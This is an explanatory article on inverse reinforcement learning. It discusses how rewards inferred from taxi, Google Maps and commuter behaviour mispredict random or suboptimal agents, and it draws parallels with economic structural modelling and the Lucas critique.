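# Why inverse reinforcement learning mispredicts suboptimal and stochastic agents

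## Background: from recorded behaviour to a reward, and from a reward to a forecast

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, and a larger number means a greater gain for the agent. Machine learning researchers took up the problem around 2000, largely because they wanted programs that could copy skilled people at tasks, such as driving, whose goal nobody could write down precisely. Because an inferred reward describes what the agent is trying to achieve, it can also be used to forecast what the agent will do next or what it would do somewhere else. Such forecasts often fail when the agent makes mistakes or acts at random, because of the way IRL links a reward to behaviour.

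In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) ran an early large test, predicting which roads taxi drivers would take between a known start and a known destination. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in and around Pittsburgh, covering twelve weeks, more than 3,000 hours of driving and over 100,000 miles. They fitted one reward function for all the drivers to a fifth of the usable trips and forecast the routes of the other 7,403. On average the forecast matched 78.79% of the distance driven, and on 52.98% of the trips it matched at least nine tenths of the distance. A much cruder rule, which always predicts the fastest route given the speed of each road, scored 72.38% and 43.12%. The inferred reward therefore improved the first measure by about six points and the second by about ten, but nearly half of the trips still differed from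 the forecast by more than a tenth of their length. The test conditions were also favourable, because both sets of trips came from the same city and drivers. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group used taxi data to forecast the next turn and to guess the destination of a half-finished trip.

### The Markov decision process

Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of sequential choices. An MDP consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. In the taxi model, the states are more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions are about 900,000 transitions between segments at intersections. The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of the next state s′ given the present state s and action a. On a road map each action has only one outcome, since a left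 turn always leads to the road on the left, but in other settings an action can have several possible outcomes. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

The reward r(s, a) is what the agent gains by taking action a in state s. For the taxi drivers all rewards are negative, that is, costs, and each cost is a weighted sum of features of the road such as its type, its speed, its number of lanes and the sharpness of the turn. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂, so with γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its size. (Taxi trips end, which allowed Ziebart and colleagues simply to add up the costs.)

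A policy, π(a | s), is the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. To compare actions one needs their Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, computes Q-values one step at a time:

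Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states. V(s′), the value of a next state, is the average of the Q-values there, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. If the agent acts optimally from then on, V(s′) is the largest of those Q-values.

The best action now can depend on how well the agent will act later. For example, a driver at a junction can take the highway or a back street. The highway gives a reward of −10 and leads to the destination with probability 0.8 and into a jam with probability 0.2. In the jam, the driver can take an exit, for a reward of −15, or wait it out, for a reward of −30. The back street gives a reward of −14 and never jams. With γ = 0.9, the highway's Q-value is −10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−15) = −12.7 if the driver would take the exit, which beats the back street's −14. If the driver would wait, the highway's Q-value is −10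 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−30) = −15.4, so the back street is better.

### Fitting a reward, then planning with it

Planning derives a policy from a reward function. Given the dynamics and the discount factor, the analyst predicts how the agent will act using a behaviour model, which is the assumed rule by which a reward function produces a policy. In one behaviour model, the agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value. In another, the agent follows a softmax policy, which gives every action some chance but exponentially favours those with higher Q-values. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this mapping as a function from the discount factor, reward and dynamics to the policy. IRL tries to invert this function to recover the reward from the policy.

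Forecasting with IRL therefore takes two steps. First, the analyst fits a reward by searching through candidate reward functions, solving the MDP for each and keeping the one whose policy best matches the recorded behaviour. Second, the analyst puts the fitted reward into an MDP that describes the setting of interest, solves it with the same behaviour model and derives the forecast from the resulting policy. If the setting has changed, the new MDP has different dynamics or actions but the same reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give this as a reason to infer a reward instead of only copying the policy. When the environment changes, an analyst who has the reward can use it to compute a new policy, which a copied policy alone does not allow.

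Suppose the driver at the junction always takes the highway and leaves every jam by the exit. The analyst knows all of this driver's costs except that of the back street, and assumes the driver is optimal. Any back-street cost above 12.7 then fits the recorded behaviour, and the analyst chooses 14. Roadworks now raise the chance of a jam from 0.2 to 0.5. The highway's Q-value falls to −10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−15) = −16.75 while the back street's stays at −14, so the analyst forecasts that the driver will switch to the back street.

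### Four classical methods

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for an agent whose behaviour is optimal. In the basic version, the analyst supplies the agent's entire policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. Optimality then becomes a set of inequalities, which Oh derives from the Bellman equation in the course slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In every state, the agent's action must lead on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. The value of a state under a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so the inequalities are also linear and easy for a computer to handle. However, too many reward functions satisfy them, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell choose among these by looking for a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives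 by a wide margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also list a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. The output is a single reward function, selected by criteria that reflect convenience more than anything known about the agent.

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, no longer required a complete policy. Their method needs sample trajectories, the dynamics and a list of features, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. They describe the expert as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise this reward. The method repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection, until no weights give the expert more than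 a small advantage. A mixture of the collected policies then accumulates nearly the same discounted features as the expert. Since reward is a weighted sum of features, the mixture also earns nearly the same reward, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng state that the procedure need not recover the true reward. This is acceptable for someone who wants a robot to drive as well as a person, but it can mislead a forecaster, because two policies can collect equal amounts of every feature on quite different roads.

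Ramachandran and Amir dealt with the surplus of solutions by keeping them all and giving each a probability. Their analyst starts from a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it with each recorded state and action. In their likelihood, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value. A confidence parameter sets how steeply it grows, so the expert can make mistakes. They still assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward, follows a policy that stays constant over time and is not exploring. The output is a posterior distribution over rewards, and they prove that planning with its mean minimises the expected loss of value when the analyst must commit to one policy. With one particular prior and a fully known optimal policy, the most probable reward is the same as Ng and Russell's answer. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on suboptimal simulated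 agents, one that had stopped learning early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did, and its policies lost less value under those rewards, but neither measure shows how well it would forecast the agents' next actions.

The 2008 taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum entropy method. It starts from trajectories, a model of the environment and features, and requires the average feature totals to match the record. Many distributions over routes meet that requirement, and the method chooses the one with the greatest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the record. In a deterministic environment, routes with equal total reward are equally probable, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. The method returns both the feature weights and a stochastic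 policy, which directly gives the probabilities needed for a forecast. For environments in which actions have uncertain outcomes, the paper relies on an approximation that assumes this uncertainty has little effect on behaviour.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) removed that weakness. An agent in an uncertain environment learns how things turn out only after it has acted, so the paper's method measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent could have observed by then. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the older measure also counts the randomness of the environment, which biases the modelled agent towards gambles. The 2010 method also comes with a guarantee about prediction. Among all policies that use only the information available at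 each step, it minimises the worst-case prediction error, on a logarithmic score, over the behaviours that share the recorded feature averages. This does not guarantee that the error is small. In a helicopter experiment, Ziebart and colleagues took a good hovering controller, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps. The reward their method inferred from these flights gave a controller at least as good as the noisy demonstrations, while a maximum margin method did poorly because no reward made the noisy flights optimal. The experiment measured how well the new controller flew rather than how well it predicted the demonstrator, and a controller that hovers better than the demonstrator is an inaccurate forecast of it.

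Most later work kept this framework and extended it. Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL, and its successors replace the hand-picked features with neural networks. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps system with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. Its developers reported route recommendations that were 16 to 24% better. Although recommending a route differs from forecasting one, the same fitted reward can be used for both.

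### The same machinery in economics

Economists had built much of this before IRL had a name. In 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended the standard economic model of a single choice to sequences of choices, and this work grew into the field of dynamic discrete choice. The agent in Rust's model always takes the action that is best for it, but each action's payoff includes a small shock that the agent can see and the economist cannot. If the shocks follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the agent's choices look to the economist exactly like a softmax policy. Rust's estimation method also has the structure of the fitting step described above, with an outer search over rewards and an inner loop that solves the MDP for each candidate reward.

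Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when their scales are matched, the economists' model and entropy-based IRL have the same Q-values and policy, and generate records with the same probabilities. So no amount of this kind of data can distinguish an agent that likes to vary its actions from one that reacts to something the observer has missed.

Economists had a different purpose. From the beginning, they wanted to predict how people would respond to a government policy that nobody had yet tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data could not show how buyers would react to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then solved the model again with other rates. They concluded that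 a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide. The lack of variation in the tax made a structural model necessary, but it also means there is little past data to check the forecast against.

### Random agents, bad choices and uncertain environments

A forecaster has to distinguish stochastic behaviour from suboptimal behaviour in the records. A stochastic agent chooses at random, so it may act differently each time it is in the same state. A suboptimal agent chooses worse than it could, judged by its own reward. Neither property implies the other, but people often confuse them because many recorded mistakes look like noise.

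A driver at the junction can be stochastic, suboptimal, both or neither. With Q-values of −12.7 for the highway and −14 for the back street, a driver who picks the back street at random one morning in ten is both stochastic and suboptimal, and loses 0.13 a morning on average. If the back street's Q-value were also −12.7, the driver could toss a coin every day and lose nothing, which would be stochastic but optimal. A driver who sits out every jam, though taking the exit carries half the penalty, is suboptimal but not random, and an observer could predict that driver perfectly after watching a few jams.

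Randomness can also come from the environment, so two days can unfold differently under the same policy. The highway jams on one day in five whatever the driver intends. Abbeel and Ng ran their simulations on a grid where 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Their expert followed an optimal policy, yet its path must have contained plenty of steps that no sensible agent would choose. An observer who saw only the agent's positions, and not its attempted moves, could easily mistake those steps for poor choices.

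Even when the randomness appears in the choices themselves, it can be explained in several ways. As Rawat and Rust point out, Bayesian IRL treats departures from the best action as optimisation errors, entropy-based IRL treats them as the result of a taste for mixing actions, and dynamic discrete choice treats them as sensible responses to something missing from the recorded data. For example, a driver who takes the back street whenever the radio reports a crash looks random to anyone who cannot hear the radio. The distinction matters for forecasting because someone who obtains the traffic bulletins can predict that driver's choices almost exactly, while no further information will help predict the choices of a driver who tosses a coin.

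A forecast based on an inferred reward can go wrong in two ways. The first is misspecification, where the analyst assumes the wrong behaviour model. If the driver sits out jams from habit but the analyst assumes an optimal agent, the fitted reward has to make sitting in traffic at least as good for this driver as taking the exit, and every later forecast relies on that false preference. The second is a non-identifiable reward, meaning that other rewards explain the observed policy equally well, however much data there is. The analyst at the junction chose a cost of 14 for the back street and forecast that the roadworks would make the driver switch. A cost of 20 would have fitted the record equally well, but the forecast would then have been that the driver stays on the highway.

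## Saying what is to be forecast, and whether a reward is needed

The back-street costs of 14 and 20 lead to different forecasts only because of the roadworks. If the roads stay unchanged, an analyst forecasting tomorrow's route can ignore both costs, because the driver has always taken the highway and will probably take it again. Copying the observed policy without inferring a reward is called behaviour cloning. Rawat and Rust compare it to "reduced-form" models in economics, which summarise how people behave, and compare IRL to "structural" models, which infer what people want. The forecaster's choice between the two depends on how the forecast setting differs from the one in which the behaviour was recorded.

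### Forecasts in the same environment

If the same agent will act in the same environment, the analyst can often forecast its actions without inferring a reward, by dividing the number of times it took an action in a state by the number of times it was in that state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that this fraction converges to the true policy as the record grows, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state. So a driver who took the highway on 90 of 100 mornings will take it on about 90% of later ones, and the analyst need not know whether the other ten were mistakes, random choices or responses to traffic reports on the radio. Inferring a reward can make this forecast worse. If the analyst assumes the driver is optimal and fits a reward that favours the highway, the forecast becomes 100%.

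Counting works badly in states that the agent rarely visited. If the 100 mornings included only two jams, a copied policy for jams would rest on two observations, and there would be nothing to copy for a street the driver never entered. A reward based on road features assigns a value to every street on the map, so the analyst can plan a route from anywhere. The forecast then assumes that the driver weighs those features the same way on unfamiliar streets, which the analyst cannot confirm from the record. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats a reward as consistent with the record if it explains the agent's choices in the states that the agent reaches.

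Rarely visited states matter more in a forecast of a whole trip than in a forecast of the next turn, because one wrong turn can lead to streets where the record gives little guidance. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues note that the losses from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a copied policy has a 1% chance of going wrong at each road segment and never gets back on course. On average, it would differ from the driver's route on 2 segments of a 20-segment trip and 37 segments of a 100-segment trip. An analyst who forecasts one turn at a time, and sees where the driver went before making the next forecast, avoids this build-up.

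A new destination also needs a new policy, even if the map is unchanged. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that taxi drivers weigh road features the same way wherever they are going, so they could use one set of weights for every destination. This also leaves much less to fit. On a map with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, a table of rewards needs 3,000 entries, while a table of policies needs 3,000 for each destination, or three million if every segment can be a destination.

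### Forecasts after a change

When roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 0.5, the copied policy still predicts that the driver will take the highway, whereas an analyst with a reward can plan again. After some changes, every reward that fits the record gives the same forecast, but after others the forecasts differ. Behaviour cloning can also work if similar changes have happened before. Rawat and Rust explain that reduced-form models can predict the effect of a change when there is enough past variation to include it as a variable. If the chance of a jam had ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 over the years, and the driver knew about it, the analyst could look up what the driver did when it was near 0.5.

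Removing an option can change choices made well before it. Suppose there are no roadworks, the back street has a reward of −14 and the city closes the exit from the jam. The driver must now wait out every jam for a reward of −30, which lowers the highway's Q-value from −12.7 to −15.4. An optimal driver switches to the back street, although neither road at the junction has changed. A copied policy still predicts the highway, even if the analyst deletes the exit from it. If the city instead opens a new road, the copied policy has no probability for it. A reward can be used to evaluate the new road, but only if it depends on features that the new road shares with the old ones.

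An analyst can add a known payment or penalty to a reward learned by IRL only if the two are in the same unit. Ziebart and colleagues expressed their learned road penalties in seconds, including 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes with many short roads. To forecast the effect of a two-dollar toll, an analyst would also need to know how many seconds a driver would give up to save two dollars. The analyst cannot estimate that figure from a record in which no choice involves money.

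### The Lucas critique

The argument for inferring a reward is that preferences stay fixed while behaviour adapts to circumstances. Robert Lucas made an earlier version of this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Lucas criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. The equations in these models summarised how people had made decisions. But people's decisions depend on what they expect, so a new policy that changes their expectations also changes the equations. Lucas concluded that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can forecast the effects of a different policy.

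In one of Lucas's examples, a consumer spends a fixed share of "permanent income", the steady income they expect in the long run, which they estimate from present and past earnings. An economist who observes this consumer for years can find an equation that predicts spending well from those earnings. Then the government announces a permanent supplement of 100 a month. If the consumer spends 90% of permanent income, spending rises by 90 at once. But the equation treats the supplement like any other rise in earnings, which might not last. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights on past earnings that shrink by 30% a month, it predicts a rise of 30 in the first month, 48 in the second and 76 in the fifth. The consumer's preferences have not changed, and an economist who knew them could have forecast the response correctly.

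Lucas also considered a tax credit for companies that buy equipment, which earlier forecasts had treated as permanent. If companies know that the credit lasts for one year on average and then disappears for five, they have a reason to buy while it is available. Lucas calculated that its effect on investment could then be about 4.5 times as large as the earlier method implied. So a forecaster who adds a payment to an inferred reward must also model how long the agent expects it to last. Sargent (1980), in *Interpreting Economic Time Series*, treats the way taxes and prices change over time as one of the constraints people face, and in an MDP this constraint is part of the dynamics.

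*Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1980) illustrates the critique with American football. The economics blogger himaginary reproduces the passage in *アメフトがミクロ的基礎付けについて教えてくれること* (2017). A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance ten yards. On fourth down in its own territory, Houston usually punted, kicking the ball away to the other side. Someone who didn't understand football could still predict that Houston would do the same against a new team in Portland. But if the league allowed six downs, Houston would have no reason to punt on the fourth, and the prediction would fail.

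Cao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IRL. An analyst can imitate an agent in its current environment with any reward that reproduces its policy, but may need the agent's actual reward to predict what it would do elsewhere.

### What has to carry over

This argument holds only if both the reward and the behaviour model carry over to the new setting. The driver must dislike waiting in traffic as much as before the roadworks, and must still turn preferences into choices in the same way. Suppose the driver follows a softmax policy, where a number called the temperature sets how random the choices are. With a temperature of 1 and a back-street cost of 14, the driver should take the highway on about 6% of mornings during the roadworks. If confusion around the roadworks raises the temperature to 3, the driver will take the highway on more than a quarter of mornings, even though the reward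 is the same.

Football also shows why the behaviour model has to be right. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used play-by-play data to estimate the payoffs from kicking and from trying for a first down, and found that professional teams systematically depart from the better choice. Sargent's forecast that Houston would stop punting requires only a rough idea of what teams want, but forecasting exactly when they would punt under the new rules also requires a model of their mistakes.

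The agent also has to notice the change. Lucas argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond to new conditions only when both understand those conditions in the same way. The economics writer Chris Dillow, whom himaginary quotes, doubts that people pay much attention to economic policy. In 1980 the British government announced targets for monetary growth to lower people's expectations of inflation, but these did not fall as it had hoped. When people ignore a change, a copy of their old behaviour can forecast better than a model in which they respond to it.

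A different problem arises when the agent changes, as when a driver learns a shortcut or starts to value time more highly. If only the driver's knowledge has changed, the analyst can keep the old reward and update the behaviour model. If the driver's preferences have changed, the analyst has to refit both the reward and the copied policy. Lucas described how economic forecasters did this by adjusting their equations to recent errors. The economists Cooley and Prescott had formalised the practice by letting an equation's coefficients drift at random, so that old observations count for less. This worked well for short-term forecasts, but with random drift the uncertainty grows without limit the further ahead one forecasts. Refitting also comes too late for a sudden change, such as the jump in spending habits that Lucas expected from a tax announced as temporary.

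### Taxi routes and Google Maps

The large published successes of IRL in route forecasting come from environments that changed little, if at all. In the Pittsburgh taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues fitted a maximum entropy model and two other kinds of IRL model to the same trips. The maximum entropy model matched nearly 79% of the distance, and the other two matched 75.29% and 77.74%. All three did better than always predicting the fastest route, so inferring a reward helped whichever method they used.

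Barnes and colleagues, working on a far larger scale, measured the 16 to 24% improvement in Google Maps routes by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the driver took. The percentages are relative to a hand-tuned rule that picks the fastest route after adding penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, so about half of the trips still differed from the recommendation. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers and comes from test cities, because worldwide data were unavailable. All the trips were made with navigation switched on, so its suggestions may have influenced the routes people took.

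These results do not show how well the rewards would forecast behaviour in a changed environment. Barnes and colleagues took all their trips from the same two weeks and split them by date, so they tested the reward on the roads it was fitted to. Any other reward that produced the same routes on those roads would have scored just as well, even if it forecast different routes after a bridge closure. The test also barely distinguishes between behaviour models. With the most flexible reward, a model in which drivers weigh alternative routes for one step matched 49.9% of car trips in nine test cities, compared with 50.3% for a limited number of steps and 50.1% for the whole trip. To find out which reward and behaviour model still forecast well after a change, a forecaster needs records from before and after one, ideally from a field experiment.

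There is also direct evidence that the Google Maps reward contains more than preferences. Nearly all of its parameters are separate adjustments for individual road segments. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the fitting procedure compensated with a large positive reward for that segment. The adjustment improves the forecast while the map is wrong, but if someone corrected the map and kept the adjustment, the forecast could send too many drivers through the gate. A newly built road would have no adjustment at all. Accuracy fell when Barnes and colleagues applied rewards from one region to another, but both the roads and the drivers were different, so the test cannot show whether the drop came from different preferences or from a reward fitted to local details.

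| Forecast | What can answer it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent later, same environment | Behaviour cloning | Too few observations |
| Rarely visited states | A reward based on features that also occur in familiar states | The agent weighs the features differently there |
| Changed dynamics | A reward and the new dynamics; behaviour cloning if the record includes similar changes | Rewards that fit the record equally well give different forecasts |
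| Option added or removed | A reward that covers all the available options | The new option has unfamiliar features, or the change affects earlier choices |
| Known payment or penalty added | A reward in the same unit as the payment | The analyst misjudges its value to the agent or how long the agent expects it to last |
| Agent that changes | Refitting on recent behaviour; the old reward if only knowledge or skill has changed | A sudden change leaves no time to refit |

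## Assuming an optimal agent

An analyst needs a reward to plan again after a change. Ng and Russell inferred one by assuming that the agent always takes the best available action. This assumption causes the most trouble when the agent's actions vary in the same state, because the analyst then infers either no preference or a preference of unknown size.

### The inequalities and the linear programme

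Let π(s) be the action that the agent takes in state s. The agent is optimal if, in every state and for every action a,

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where both Q-values assume that the agent follows π afterwards. In other words, the agent cannot gain by departing from its policy for one step. That is enough, because in an MDP an agent that cannot gain from a single departure cannot gain from a series of them either.

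Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set out how Ng and Russell turn this condition into constraints on the rewards alone. Let the vector r_π hold the reward of the observed action in each state, and let the matrix P_π hold the probabilities of the next state under those actions. The Bellman equation for the observed policy is V = r_π + γP_πV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r_π, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the inequalities gives, for every action a,

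r_π − r_a + γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r_π ≥ 0

The term r_π − r_a is the difference in immediate rewards, and the remaining term is the difference in later rewards. The analyst already knows γ and the probabilities, so only the rewards are unknown.

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell use a linear programme, a standard procedure for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. In Choi and Kim's version it maximises

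Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |r(s, a)|

while keeping every reward between −R_max and R_max. The first sum is the margin, the total amount by which the observed actions beat all the alternatives. The second is a penalty on the size of the rewards, and the analyst chooses its weight λ. The original version used only the smallest margins. Choi and Kim had more success with the sum, because the original can fail when several policies are optimal.

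In the example of the driver at the junction, changing λ can reverse the prediction. The highway has a Q-value of −12.7, and the only unknown is the back street's cost, c. The margin at the junction is c − 12.7 and the penalty on c is λc. If λ is 0.9, each extra unit of cost adds 0.1 to the objective, so the programme raises c to its limit. That limit must be at least 30, the cost of waiting out a jam, so suppose it is 30. If λ is 1.1, each extra unit lowers the objective, so the solution is the smallest cost consistent with the driver's choice, 12.7. When roadworks lower the highway's Q-value to −16.75, the driver is predicted to stay on the highway if c is 30 but switch to the back street if c is 12.7. The driver's observed behaviour gives no basis for choosing between the two values of λ.

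### Why a reward of zero always fits

If every reward is zero, every Q-value is zero too, and each inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is then optimal, including the observed one. Every policy is also optimal if every action in every state earns the same reward.

Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing the agent in more environments can eliminate many rewards, but never the zero reward. No method can guarantee to recognise an agent that has no preferences either, because such an agent may happen to behave exactly like one that has them. Some papers, such as *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026), exclude this case by assumption.

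Ng and Russell's margin term keeps the programme from setting every reward to zero, unless the penalty weight λ is large enough. The margin doesn't measure how strong the agent's preferences are, because the scale of the rewards depends on R_max, a limit the analyst chooses. Doubling all the rewards doubles both the margin and the penalty, so whenever the objective is positive and all the rewards are unknown, the programme enlarges them until one reaches R_max.

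### What one stray action does

So far the agent has always taken the same action in a given state, but people are less regular. In lecture slides on IRL, Martin lists practical problems, including that people solve the same task in different ways and that one person is not always consistent.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) gives the optimality condition for a policy that may be random. Every action that the agent takes with positive probability, however small, must have a Q-value equal to the value of the state, and every other action must have a Q-value no higher than that. If an exactly optimal driver takes the highway on 99 mornings in 100 and another road on the rest, the two roads must have equal Q-values, just as they would if the driver chose by tossing a coin.

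If the analyst assumes that the agent is optimal, a single exception can cancel the evidence of a preference from all its other choices. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives an example of a one-step problem with many states and two actions. One action earns the same unknown reward θ in every state, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the other earns nothing. If the agent takes the first action in all of, say, 1,000 states, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the other action in just one of them, only θ = 0 fits, so the analyst must infer that the agent is indifferent between the actions, even though it chose the first in 999 states.

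Rare actions also make the inference depend on how long the analyst watches. Suppose a driver takes the back street one morning in 10,000. An analyst who watches for 1,000 mornings has about a 90% chance of never seeing this, and will infer that the highway is at least as good. An analyst who does see it must infer that the two roads are equally good. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes a known minimum probability for every action that an optimal but random expert takes, and shows that the problem is not learnable without this assumption. If an agent sometimes takes every action, more data makes the inference worse, because the analyst eventually has to conclude that the agent is indifferent between all of them.

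An analyst can treat the rarer action as a mistake and fit the reward to the more common one. This restores a preference but doesn't determine its size, because the inequality only requires the more common action to be at least as good as the other. The analyst has also discarded the observations of the rarer action, the only data that might have shown how much better the more common action is.

### The commuter and the toll

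A commuter takes route A on 70% of days and route B on 30%. The choice does not affect the next day, so only the current day's reward matters. The city then puts a toll on route A that lowers its reward by 1 unit, and an analyst must forecast how often the commuter will still use it.

If the commuter is assumed to be exactly optimal, their use of both routes implies that they are indifferent between them. Any toll on A then makes B strictly better, so the forecast for A falls from 70% to 0%. A toll of 0.01 has the same effect as a toll of 1, and a discount of 0.01 would raise the forecast for A to 100%. Even without a toll, the inferred reward doesn't predict the observed split, because any split between two equally good routes is optimal.

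If the analyst instead reads the B days as mistakes, A is better by some amount g. The commuter keeps using A if g is more than 1 and switches to B if g is less than 1. Both kinds of reward fit the 70 days in 100 equally well.

| Reading of the record | How much better A is | Forecast for A, toll of 0.01 | Forecast for A, toll of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commuter is exactly optimal | 0 | 0% | 0% |
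| The B days are mistakes | 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| The B days are mistakes | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

The linear programme would return a value for g, but R_max and λ would determine that value. With R_max at 1 and λ below 1, it gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1, so g is 2 and the commuter stays on A. With R_max at 0.4, g is 0.8 and the commuter leaves A. A softmax model instead estimates the preference from the 70:30 split.

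### Certain forecasts about an uncertain agent

Every forecast in the table is 0% or 100%, and this happens in problems other than the commuter's too. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* notes that a discounted MDP of the usual kind always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time. Planning software normally returns such a policy, with one action per state. When two actions tie, it typically picks one by an arbitrary rule.

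A forecast of this kind is overconfident about a stochastic agent even when the predicted action is right. Suppose g is 1.5 and the toll doesn't change the commuter's habits. The analyst forecasts A on every day of a five-day week, but the chance of that is only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The overconfidence grows with the length of the sequence. A driver who takes the best turn with probability 0.9 at each of ten junctions completes the planned route on only 35% of trips, but the analyst predicts it with certainty.

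Uncertainty about the reward does not fix this. An analyst who thinks there is a 70% chance that g exceeds 1 can forecast A with probability 0.7 for any single day, but the model still implies that the commuter will take A on all of the next 100 days or on none. It assigns zero probability to the commuter taking A on exactly 70 of them.

### Allowing for a known loss

Several methods compare the agent with an optimal one but allow it to act suboptimally. They differ mainly in what the analyst has to know about how the agent falls short.

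*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) considers an agent that pursues a series of subgoals, as animals do in many behavioural experiments. The paper relaxes some of the constraints so that the agent need only be optimal in some states and for part of the time, and it infers a separate reward for each subgoal. The analyst has to divide the record of the agent's behaviour correctly, and a forecaster would also have to know which subgoal the agent will pursue next.

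To allow for errors in general, the analyst can assume a limit on the agent's loss, which is the total reward an optimal policy would earn minus the total the agent's policy earns. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024) estimates a set of rewards under which the expert is near-optimal, with a parameter that controls how far to relax the constraints. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the loss lies between known bounds L and U.

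A limit on the commuter's average loss can settle the forecast, which the record alone could not. If A is better by g, using B on 30% of days loses 0.3g a day on average. Suppose the analyst knows that the commuter loses at most 0.15 a day. Then g is at most 0.5, so the toll of 1 outweighs it and B becomes the best route under every reward that fits. A limit of 0.6 doesn't settle the forecast, because g can be anything up to 2. Adding a minimum loss rules out indifference between the routes but little else. If the loss is between 0.45 and 0.6, either A is better by 1.5 to 2, or B is better by about 0.64 to 0.86 and the commuter chooses the worse route on 70% of days. These two possibilities give opposite forecasts.

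Lazzati and colleagues also grade how badly each reward fits, instead of judging only whether it fits. When they assume an optimal expert, the grade is the expert's loss under that reward, so a higher grade means a worse fit. In their example, someone chooses a muffin when they could have had a cake. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake gets a grade of 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake gets a grade of 1. With enough data, their method has a chosen probability of estimating the grades of all the candidate rewards to within a chosen error. When the estimates are that accurate, it can misclassify only rewards whose grades are near the threshold for acceptance.

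That guarantee covers value, but a forecaster needs to predict actions. The reward with the excellent grade of 0.01 makes cake the best choice, so planning with it always predicts cake, even for someone who has only ever taken the muffin. Another reward, which assigns 0.99 to the muffin and 1 to the soup, gets the same grade and predicts soup.

### Several experts of different skill

Poiani and colleagues use suboptimal experts to learn more about the reward of an optimal one. For example, a racing team can watch professionals, test drivers and newcomers. The analyst needs the optimal expert's policy and, for each suboptimal expert, an upper bound ξ on how much value that expert loses from any starting state. All the experts must share the same reward.

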